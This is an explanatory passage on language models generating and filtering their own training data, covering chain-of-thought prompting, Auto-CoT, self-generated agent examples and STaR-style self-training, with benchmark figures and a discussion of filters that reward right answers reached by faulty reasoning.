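# Can language models curate their own fine-tuning data? Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought as self-improvement

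## What it means for a model to curate its own training data

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numerical settings (billions of them in a large model). Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to a chosen body of text, and data curation is the work of choosing that text. Until the early 2020s, people did most of this work, either by hand or with simple rules they had written. Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models for it, and in some experiments a model prepares the data it then learns from. Researchers can measure how well this works by comparing the trained model with the earlier one.

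### Prompting and fine-tuning

An example of a short word problem is "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?" The answer is 9.

One way to get an answer from a model is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved problems in the model's input, adding the apple question at the end, and letting the model continue in the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method popular with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 typically received between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its input had room for, and its weights stayed fixed. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

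Arithmetic was harder. The apple problem comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The prompt first gives one solved problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls, buys two cans of 3, and ends up with 11. When this example gave only the answer, the model answered 27 apples. When the example also showed the steps (two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. These steps between question and answer are called a chain of thought, and prompting with examples that include them is called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on nearly all their maths tests. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models.

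Two experiments tested why chain-of-thought prompting helps. The model did about as well with no reasoning steps as it did when it printed a row of dots in their place or wrote its reasoning after the answer. So the content and the order of the steps both mattered. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than they did without them, which matters if the chains are to be used as training data.

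Newer models rarely need worked examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series did as well or better in most settings with a plain instruction to reason step by step. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from examples. Some of the apparent benefit for strong models came from a scoring error. Common test software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples tended to put their answer in a marked box, so the software counted correct answers as wrong. The examples had mostly been teaching the models a format. This is convenient for data curation because a strong model can now produce step-by-step solutions in bulk from a one-sentence instruction.

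None of this changes the model. Delete the tennis-ball example and the next user gets the same model as before. Fine-tuning is different. It takes an existing model and trains it further on a chosen, usually small, set of examples, each pairing an input $x$ with a target text $y$. The training program computes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th fragment of the target, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes $L$ smaller. If $x$ is the apple question and $y$ is the worked solution, the model becomes a little more likely to write that solution unprompted. With enough varied problems it should become more likely to solve one about pears as well. Brown and colleagues put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, and warned that a model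 can latch on to accidental quirks of a narrow set.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the trade-off in much the same terms. Material in the prompt has to be included again with every query, while fine-tuning stores it in the weights but requires a separate training run. The paper proposes a network that converts a document directly into weight changes. A model with those changes does better than one that has never seen the document, but worse than one that has it in the prompt.

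The two techniques can also build on each other, which is where self-curation begins. In context distillation, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a model learns to behave without a prompt as it does with one. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had a model answer questions with a helpful prompt, then fine-tuned the same model to give those answers without the prompt.

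| Task and measure | No prompt, before training | With prompt or written steps | No prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following task instructions (Rouge-L, a word-overlap score) | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Writing database queries from four examples (% exact match) | 0.3 | 27.7 | 22.1 |
| Adding 8-digit numbers (% correct) | 0 | 93 | 95 |

The addition result needs a qualification, because Snell and colleagues had first used 500 worked additions to teach the small model to write out its sums. The database result is more suggestive. Fine-tuning on data that the model had produced with the four human-written examples in its prompt reached 22.1%, while fine-tuning directly on those examples reached only 13.4%, so the examples were more useful for generating training data than as training data.

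### The loop

Snell and colleagues did not check whether the model's answers were right before training on them. A fuller procedure adds a check and then goes round again. With the apple problem it runs like this:

1. Generate. The model writes, say, four solutions. Two of them go 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9. One forgets about lunch and arrives at 29. The last goes 20 + 6 = 26, 26 − 23 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9, which is nonsense with the right number at the end.
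2. Filter. Some rule decides which solutions to keep. If the rule compares the final number with an answer key, three survive, including the nonsense.
3. Train. Fine-tuning on the survivors makes solutions like them more likely. Each survivor is a rationale, a chain of thought attached to one question and its answer.
4. Repeat. The new model takes the old one's place at step 1 and tries again, on the same problems or fresh ones.

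Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, that had ended in the right answer on GSM8K, and found that two had got there by coincidence. They also read 50 that had ended in a wrong answer, and 46% of these were almost correct, with a calculation error or a single missing step. An answer-key filter would therefore have kept a few chains with faulty reasoning and discarded many that were nearly sound. The samples are small, and luck would probably play a much larger part on yes-or-no questions.

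Besides an answer key, the filter can be a program that tests generated code, a vote among the model's own answers, or a model that grades the outputs. At industrial scale, several of these steps are part of a longer training process. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by starting from a few thousand seed examples, applying reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs which score well), and then sampling solutions from the result and fine-tuning again. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning samples, from which DeepSeek kept only correct responses, and about 200,000 samples of other kinds. DeepSeek then applied another round of reinforcement learning.

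### What counts as curation

The most obvious way for a model to curate its training data is to write examples. It can write a new problem about pears, along with the solution. In Snell and colleagues' database experiment, the model wrote both the practice questions and the answers.

Labelling means attaching a judgement to existing text, such as marking a solution correct or scoring a web page 4 out of 5. Selecting means acting on such judgements. Building the web dataset FineWeb-Edu involved both. Its makers had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to choose which pages to keep. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), reports that models trained on the selected pages did 12% better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 24% better on ARC, a set of science questions,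 than models trained on unfiltered pages.

A model can also rewrite the text it finds. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises a piece of text and revises it to fit a list of principles.

The last step is mixing, which means choosing the proportions of different kinds of data, such as arithmetic problems, letters, stories and translations. A model trained only on arithmetic may get worse at other tasks. When Snell and colleagues taught addition to a larger model, they mixed 10,000 addition examples with 65,536 general ones. Its accuracy at answering 8-digit sums directly rose from 1% to 17%, and its score on general instructions barely changed (57 before, 58 after). DeepSeek also used a mixture, and about three-quarters of its 800,000 samples were reasoning data.

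### Curating for oneself and curating for another

The model that curates the data can be different from the model that learns from it. DeepSeek trained R1 on 800,000 samples, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the company then used the same samples to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. This was largely self-training for R1 (fine-tuning on the model's own outputs) and distillation for the Qwen and Llama models (training on a stronger model's outputs).

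The difference matters because the two kinds of result need different explanations. When a weak model improves by imitating a strong model's solutions, it gains an ability the strong model already had. When a model improves by training on its own solutions, something must have supplied what its weights did not already deliver. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student usually started with the same weights, but the teacher was also given context, such as instructions or worked examples, that the student did not see. The teacher's prompted performance was generally the upper limit for the student, which got most of the way there when the context was instructions. To exceed that limit, a model needs another source of information, and the natural candidate is the filter that selects its training data. Checking solutions against an answer key plainly adds information, but it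 is much less clear whether the model's own judgment of its work adds any.

The term "self-improvement" blurs the difference between a model curating data for itself and curating it for another model. Yang and colleagues define it to allow teacher models, outside verifiers and separate reward models, provided the loop runs without people once it has started. That definition is reasonable for a survey of automation, but it means a paper can report self-improvement when it has measured a large model teaching a small one. FineWeb-Edu is an even clearer case of a model curating for others, since the 70-billion-weight model that rated the pages was not the one that trained on them.

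### The two cases, and what "reliably" means

Pope (2023) gave an early statement of the optimistic case in *Research agenda*, an April 2023 post summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. Pope judged that language models seemed "at or above human level for many simple data curation tasks" and yet "quite far from human-level at AI research". A footnote qualified the second claim, noting that researchers were already using coding models in their work and that GPT-4 had produced leading results on one benchmark for designing network architectures. Pope based the first claim on papers in which models had improved their own training data, and offered no measurement against human curators. Pope used the two claims to argue that if models were closer to automating data work than algorithm design, people should learn to supervise the data work first.

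This was an informed judgement about the models of early 2023 that later experiments can test, and it depends heavily on the words "many" and "simple". Three years later, Yang and colleagues go further, holding that model-made data is now highly competitive with human-curated data and can surpass it on some specialised reasoning tasks. They add that expert labour is scarce and expensive, and that human feedback may stop being informative once a model is as good as the people giving it.

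The pessimist can accept nearly all of that. Rating a web page for educational value is a simple task, and a rater who is right most of the time is useful when there are billions of pages. Writing a correct solution to a problem that the model usually fails is harder, and so is recognising one. If the same weights produce the solution and grade it, a misunderstanding that causes an error in the solution may well cause one in the grade too, and training then makes the misunderstanding more likely next time. Pope shared some of this worry, and much of the post concerns biases and shifts of meaning that could build up over repeated rounds. The two sides disagree about how far success on simple, checkable tasks carries over to hard ones, and whether anything in the loop would detect it if it did not.

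Much also depends on what "reliably" means. It can mean that the trained model is better on average. In another database test, Snell and colleagues raised accuracy from 14.2% to 16.2%, with error margins of less than a percentage point on each figure, which is decent evidence of an average gain.

Someone who can do only one training run will want a method that helps on nearly every run, not just on average. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples in a prompt moved GPT-3's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Accuracy varied less with their own prompts, and worked examples by three different writers all beat the baseline comfortably. Still, when a model uses a prompt to generate its training data, the quality of that data can depend on chance choices in the prompt, such as the order of the examples.

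In the most demanding sense, the model gets better at tasks where nobody can check the answers. The apple problem has a known answer, 9, but there is no answer key for a summary of a long contract or a proposed explanation of an odd experimental result. Researchers can imitate this situation by hiding known answers from the loop and using them only for the final score. This is useful, but it limits the evidence to problems that somebody has already solved.

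## Examples a model writes for its own prompt

Putting examples a model has written back into its own prompt takes less compute than any other way of using them. It lets researchers study the first two steps of the loop, generating and filtering, without training the model.

### How Auto-CoT builds a prompt

Wei and colleagues wrote their eight worked examples by hand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-3 could write its own. Their method, Auto-CoT, starts from a set of questions without answers.

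1. Cluster. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar questions. A standard algorithm then sorts the questions into groups, usually eight.
2. Pick. From each group, the method takes the question nearest the centre, which is roughly the most typical one.
3. Generate. GPT-3 receives that question with the words "Let's think step by step" and writes a chain of thought and an answer.
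4. Discard. The method rejects the example if the question is longer than 60 tokens (text fragments) or the chain has more than five steps. On most arithmetic tests, the answer must also appear somewhere in the chain. After a rejection, the next-nearest question gets a turn.
5. Assemble. The surviving examples, one per group, go into the prompt ahead of each question that GPT-3 has to answer.

The discard rules remove wrong examples indirectly, because GPT-3's wrong examples tended to have long questions and long reasoning chains. No step checks whether an answer is right. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the rules cut the average number of wrong examples from 5 to 1.7 out of 8. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, an average of 2.3 out of 6 examples were wrong with or without the rules.

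One of the examples that Auto-CoT chose for GSM8K has a wrong answer. A shop counts 100 customers on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 in total by the third, and the question is how many came on the third day. GPT-3 answered 500 instead of 250. Auto-CoT accepted the example because its chain of reasoning is short and contains the number 500.

Even so, Auto-CoT did at least as well as the hand-written chains on all ten tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

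| Test | Instruction only | Hand-written examples, answers only | Hand-written examples with steps | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 78.7 | 33.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 40.7 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 74.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA (arithmetic) | 33.5 | 24.8 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 78.7 | 82.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 63.7 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
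| CSQA (common sense) | 64.6 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 54.8 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Joining last letters of words | 57.6 | 0.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Tracking coin flips | 91.4 | 57.2 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Auto-CoT beat the hand-written chains by about one point on average. The comparison slightly favours Auto-CoT, because it built a new set of examples for each test, while five of the six arithmetic tests shared one hand-written set. Eight examples written by hand specifically for AddSub might well have closed the gap there. With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, Auto-CoT lost on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%) and won on GSM8K and AddSub. So the model's examples were about as good as a general-purpose human set, which is good enough if the aim is to save labour.

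The gain over the bare instruction is more surprising, because GPT-3 had written the examples using that same instruction. Accuracy on MultiArith rose from 78.7% to 92.0% with no answer key and no stronger model. The examples presumably helped GPT-3 use abilities it already had. Some of the gain may just come from tidier formatting, given the scoring error that Cheng and colleagues later found in tests of newer models.

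### Why similar examples mislead

Zhang and colleagues tried skipping the clustering and showing the model the solved problems that most resembled the question at hand. On MultiArith, with GPT-3 writing the solutions, this gave 82.8% accuracy, lower than the 86.2% from examples picked at random.

Errors in the solutions caused the trouble. When the researchers repeated the test on AQuA with correct solutions from the dataset, similar examples did better than random ones (39.7% against 36.2%).

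One MultiArith question is about a chef who has to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked 8. Each takes 9 minutes, so the rest will take 63 minutes. The most similar questions were the same problem with different numbers, and GPT-3 had solved them for the time to cook all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. With these examples in its prompt, it made the same mistake and answered 135. With random examples it answered 63, although one of those examples was also wrong (it added eight children to a $35 restaurant bill and got $43).

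With only the instruction, GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong. It still got 46.9% of those 128 wrong when the prompt included examples similar to the question, compared with 25.8% when the examples were random.

Clustering helps because errors bunch together. In one of the eight MultiArith groups, GPT-3 failed on 52.3% of the questions, against 21.3% overall. Retrieval by similarity can fill a prompt with examples from that group, whereas Auto-CoT takes only one from each group. If all the errors fell in a single group, at least seven of the eight examples would be right. In practice the errors are more scattered, as the AddSub figures show, but errors from different groups are less likely to mislead the model in the same way. On MultiArith, accuracy fell fairly little even when half of Auto-CoT's examples were wrong. It fell more when all the examples came from the question's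 own group.

This protection has an obvious limit. If the model misunderstands something that runs through every kind of question, variety won't help.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the parts of the hand-written MultiArith examples to test which matter most. Attaching the questions to the wrong solutions lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 73.8%. Shuffling the reasoning chains lowered it to 43.8%, and shuffling the final answers to 17.0%. An answer that does not follow from its reasoning is therefore especially harmful, which is why one of the discard rules checks whether the answer appears in the chain.

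### Checking the examples against known answers

In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, Shum, Diao and Zhang start with a small set of questions that have answers but no reasoning. According to the survey *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023), the model writes several reasoning chains for each question. The method drops the chains whose answers don't match the known one, then searches by trial and error for the most helpful of the rest.

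Reinforced ICL applies the same answer-key filter on a larger scale. ICL stands for in-context learning, the broader term for learning from examples in a prompt. The model attempts many problems, and the rationales that reach the right answer go into one very long prompt. Newer models can fit far more examples in a prompt than GPT-3 could, so we may hope that more examples will improve results.

*From Few to Many* (2025) found that adding examples does not reliably improve accuracy. In the four tasks it examined closely, accuracy kept rising with more examples in one, rose and then levelled off in two, and fell in the fourth. A few examples had a disproportionate influence on the result. The paper's method, BRIDGE, alternates between finding a helpful subset of examples and generating new ones, and its results improved from round to round. Evidently, a rationale that reaches the right answer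 is not necessarily a good example, which also matters when the examples become training data.

Model-written rationales can also be better than human ones. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) took a prompt with human-written rationales and replaced one at a time with a model-generated rationale, which often raised accuracy. However, the human rationales did not always beat a prompt with no rationales at all, and some were one-line notes from crowd workers, such as "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time." The model's version, "Smiling and waving is not frowning", was hardly more insightful. This is decent evidence that models can match casual human annotation, but weak evidence about how they compare with careful experts.

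### Whether examples still help

Most of these results come from 2022 models, and strong newer models rarely need worked examples for maths. Cheng and colleagues tested whether better examples would help by giving Qwen2.5 models examples written by the stronger Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally beat the standard examples but only occasionally beat using no examples. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model, so it was probably making little use of them.

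Yet the examples did change which problems the model got wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B missed 183 GSM8K problems with no examples and 182 with eight, and that only 91 problems were missed both times. Although the examples barely changed accuracy when the model answered each problem once, they could still help someone collecting training data, since the two prompts together would solve more problems than either did alone.

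Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that prompting still helps reasoning models, even though these models have learned in training to write long chains of thought before they answer. They tested seven such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on six maths datasets. Adding worked examples or "Let's think step by step" improved on the bare question in 72% of cases. For the 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, five examples raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 42.3% to 79.0%.

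Those gains start from suspiciously low baselines. Given only the question, the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on MATH. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-weight model instead wrote an average of 414 reflections such as "Wait" per problem, probably because it was stuck in a loop. Five examples cut that to fewer than three, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. But the model that did best on AIME with only the question, an 8-billion-weight one, fell from 36.7% accuracy to 23.3% with examples and to 3.3% with the instruction. So the results of Ge and colleagues are better evidence that a prompt can correct a small model's failures than that reasoning models in general need worked examples.

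Most published advice recommends the opposite. DeepSeek's researchers warned that few-shot prompts might impair R1, and *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) recommends avoiding them on complex tasks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites tests in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on various cognitive psychology tasks. For models such as Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4, it suggests asking the model to think hard and giving it a larger thinking budget.

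*To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting had large benefits mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the largest gain on any benchmark, with all models combined, was 2.78 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

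Very long prompts may be an exception. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) argues that a large set of worked solutions can act as a small curriculum if they are in a sensible order. It also finds, as Zhang and colleagues did with eight examples, that choosing solutions by similarity fails for reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong models ignore worked maths examples because their training data already contained so many. If that is right, examples should help most when they show something the model has not yet learned, such as how a particular piece of software behaves.

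### Agents that reuse their own successes

An agent is a language model that runs commands and tools over many steps to complete a task. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) built an agent from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent had to find and move objects in a simulated house (ALFWorld), query databases (InterCode-SQL), or combine elements to make new ones (Wordcraft).

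The researchers gave the agent between 4 and 18 human-written examples and a set of practice tasks. Whenever it completed a practice task, the whole run went into a database, including its plan, reasoning and actions. The software environment, rather than the model, judged success and so determined which runs were stored. At each later decision, the agent retrieved the 6 or 10 most similar past runs and placed them in its prompt. The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over five trials.

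| Examples available to the agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus all its own successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Plus selection of whole databases | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Plus selection of single runs | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Plus both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Simply saving every success raised the agent's success rate to about what it would have reached with two or three attempts per task using only the human examples. On ALFWorld, this helped as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the human examples. Most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the practice tasks.

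The results varied noticeably between trials of the same procedure. An odd run saved early can influence many later runs, which then enter the database too. Some successful runs also contained bad decisions that happened not to matter there but caused failures when the agent copied them. This is a milder version of the potato problem, since the environment checks the outcome but not the steps.

Sarukkai and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to grow five databases side by side and periodically replace the worst with a copy of the best. The other was to score each saved run $\tau$ by what happened when the agent used it:

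$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times it retrieved the run during that task. A run that the agent retrieved six times in a success and four times in a failure scores 0.6. For each practice task, the method keeps only the successful run with the highest score. This is a sensible way to judge an example, because it measures whether the example helps, not only whether it was correct. However, it needs many practice tasks. With 100 practice tasks on ALFWorld, the two remedies together scored 81%, below the 84% from saving everything, and they scored higher only with 3,500. Both remedies also multiply the model calls during practice by five.

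The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the runs they had selected. On ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised success by 23 percentage points over the agent that had only human examples, while keeping the runs in the prompt raised it by 20. On Wordcraft, the gains were 19 points from fine-tuning and 14 from prompting. On InterCode-SQL, prompting gained 7 points and fine-tuning only 4.

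## Training on reasoning that reaches the known answer

Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on its own successful runs. Training a language model this way goes back to *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a small model write step-by-step solutions to thousands of questions, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. The method needs a known answer for every training question.

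### How STaR works

The researchers started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights, and sets of questions that came with answers but no reasoning. One set was CommonsenseQA (called CSQA in the Auto-CoT results), a five-option test of everyday knowledge with 9,741 training questions. They put ten worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-J wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. STaR then follows the same loop as in the apple problem, keeping only the rationales whose answers match the answer key.

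This loop eventually stalls, because a question that the model always gets wrong never enters the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model a second try at each failed question with the correct answer as a hint, a method they called rationalization. One of the worked examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT", so the rationale only has to explain that choice. If the model's rationale ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had reached the answer unaided.

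Each round fine-tunes the original GPT-J afresh, so progress carries over only through the training set. Restarting limits overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general skill. The loop ends when accuracy stops rising.

STaR approximates a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is the number of training questions that the model can expect to get right:

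$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_{r,\,a} p_\theta(r, a \mid x_i)\, R_i(a)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th question. The inner sum runs over every rationale $r$ and answer $a$ that the model might write, each weighted by its probability $p_\theta(r, a \mid x_i)$. The reward $R_i(a)$ is 1 if $a$ matches the known answer $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Training raises $J$ by moving the weights along its gradient:

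$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i \sum_{r,\,a} p_\theta(r, a \mid x_i)\, R_i(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r, a \mid x_i)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction of an ordinary fine-tuning step, which makes this rationale and answer more likely. Multiplying it by a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one keeps the step only when the answer is right, so the filter has the same effect as the reward.

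STaR approximates the exact gradient, because it uses only the model's most likely rationale for each question and makes several updates on the same batch. Rationalization departs further from the exact gradient because it draws rationales from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where the prompt includes the answer, instead of $p(r \mid x)$.

Notice that the reward depends only on the answer $a$. If the answer is right, training reinforces the rationale whatever it contains.

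### What STaR gained from the answer key

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues tested their models on the CommonsenseQA development questions, which they kept out of training, and on the GSM8K test set.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted with examples, answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, prompted with examples and rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
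| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| LaMDA (137 billion weights), prompted with rationales | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 | – |

The fairest baseline is GPT-J fine-tuned on answers only, because that training also used the whole answer key. It raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 20.9%, roughly chance, to 60.0%. Adding GPT-J's own rationales raised accuracy by another 12.5 points. On GSM8K, the rationales added 4.9 points, but the trained model still failed about nine in ten problems.

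With STaR, GPT-J nearly matched GPT-3, a model 30 times its size. But GPT-3 was trained without rationales, so the comparison is better evidence that rationales help than that small models can match large ones. Zelikman and colleagues also ran STaR until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which probably overstates its accuracy slightly.

On GSM8K, the hints added rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 40 of 7,473. Apparently GPT-J could seldom write a chain of reasoning that reached the answer, even when given the answer.

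Hints mattered much more in arithmetic, where the task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, column by column. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, even with worked examples in the prompt. One round with hints raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps. Without hints, the model generally did poorly at each length until it was good at the previous one. In a further experiment, the researchers introduced longer sums, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training.

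The model also has to be good enough to begin with. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the self-improvement loop even on arithmetic.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a model attempts 100 five-option questions, reasons soundly on 40 and guesses on the other 60. About 12 of the guesses will be right, so the filter keeps 52 rationales, of which 12 (23%) are unfounded, down from 60% before filtering. With yes-or-no questions, about 30 guesses would pass and 43% of the kept rationales would be unfounded. With open numerical answers, hardly any guesses would pass.

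The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for STaR's first round on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-J started at 36.6% accuracy. If GPT-J either reasoned soundly or guessed evenly among the options, it reasoned soundly on about 21% of the questions and guessed right on another 16%. About 43% of the first training set would then come from correct guesses. Simple tricks such as picking the option most similar to the question get about 30% right without any reasoning. If GPT-J's guesses were that accurate, about three-quarters of the training set would come from correct guesses.

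Real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into sound and unfounded. Training on rationales that reach the known answer helped even when some were unfounded, probably in part because those still end in the right answer, so the model learns something from the answer key.

Zelikman and colleagues list several kinds of bad rationales that still reached the right answer. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home and a small dog barks up something. The model's rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree". Other rationales only restated the question, or gave an answer with no reason.

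Hints made the problem worse in some experiments. In one question, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key places him at a train station. A model trained with hints wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but then answered "train station". It had apparently learned that the hinted answer is always right, whatever the reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning improved as well as the answers. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's than the reverse. They were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to human-written ones, but Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that this shows human-level reasoning. The human explanations came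 from a crowdsourced dataset in which one misspelled sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times.

The researchers also tried replacing hints with more random sampling. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, to get more varied attempts. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, GPT-J more often reached right answers through bad reasoning, and the models trained this way were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor extra sampling. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsensical.

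Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about hints in *Beyond Human Data*. In their early experiments, hints substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, so they dropped hints and sampled many attempts at a temperature of 0.7. Both findings may be correct, because they used PaLM 2, a much more capable Google model whose sampled attempts were probably sound more often.

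The problem remains in newer training methods that reward only the final answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model, calls it a fundamental challenge and cites a study of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images. GPT-4V diagnosed skin lesions correctly but failed to recognise that two of them, seen from different angles, were the same condition.

Several recent methods check the rationale as well as the answer. *ReThinker* (2026) removes examples in which the reasoning contradicts the output, which should catch cases like Billy's airport. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares many rationales for the same question and keeps the steps that most of them share. This removes unusual mistakes but would keep a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

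*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) measures how much a rationale helps a product recommender predict the known answer. The method keeps a rationale only if adding it to the customer's history makes that answer more likely. A teacher model writes the rationales, so this is distillation, but the test could also apply to self-training. One weakness of the test is that a rationale that simply names the answer would presumably score very well.

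### What the filter throws away

An answer key also removes useful reasoning, including nearly correct chains like those that Wei and colleagues found.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 reasoning traces, right and wrong together, with training on only the 421 that had reached the right answer. Training on the full set gave a score of 50.0% on AIME25, a set of competition problems, against 43.3% for the filtered set. On HMMT25, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems, and those attempts showed useful habits such as breaking a problem into parts and correcting mistakes.

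The full set was more than twice as large, though, so quantity may explain some of the difference. AIME25 also has only 30 problems, and the gap there is two problems. A fairer test would compare 421 correct traces with 421 drawn at random.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) repeatedly sampled solutions to maths problems from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On some problems, the model usually failed and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Filtering with an answer key discards all of those attempts, but a vote among the model's own answers would keep them.

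One way to use the failures is to train a separate verifier on them. V-STaR, one of the many STaR descendants listed in *RL-STaR* (2024), learns from both correct and incorrect solutions. Training a model only on its successes may also make it a worse judge of its own reliability. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR, its main baseline, often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

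### Model-written solutions against human ones

Zelikman and colleagues compared training on rationales with training on answers alone. Singh and colleagues asked whether a model's own solutions are better training data than human-written ones.

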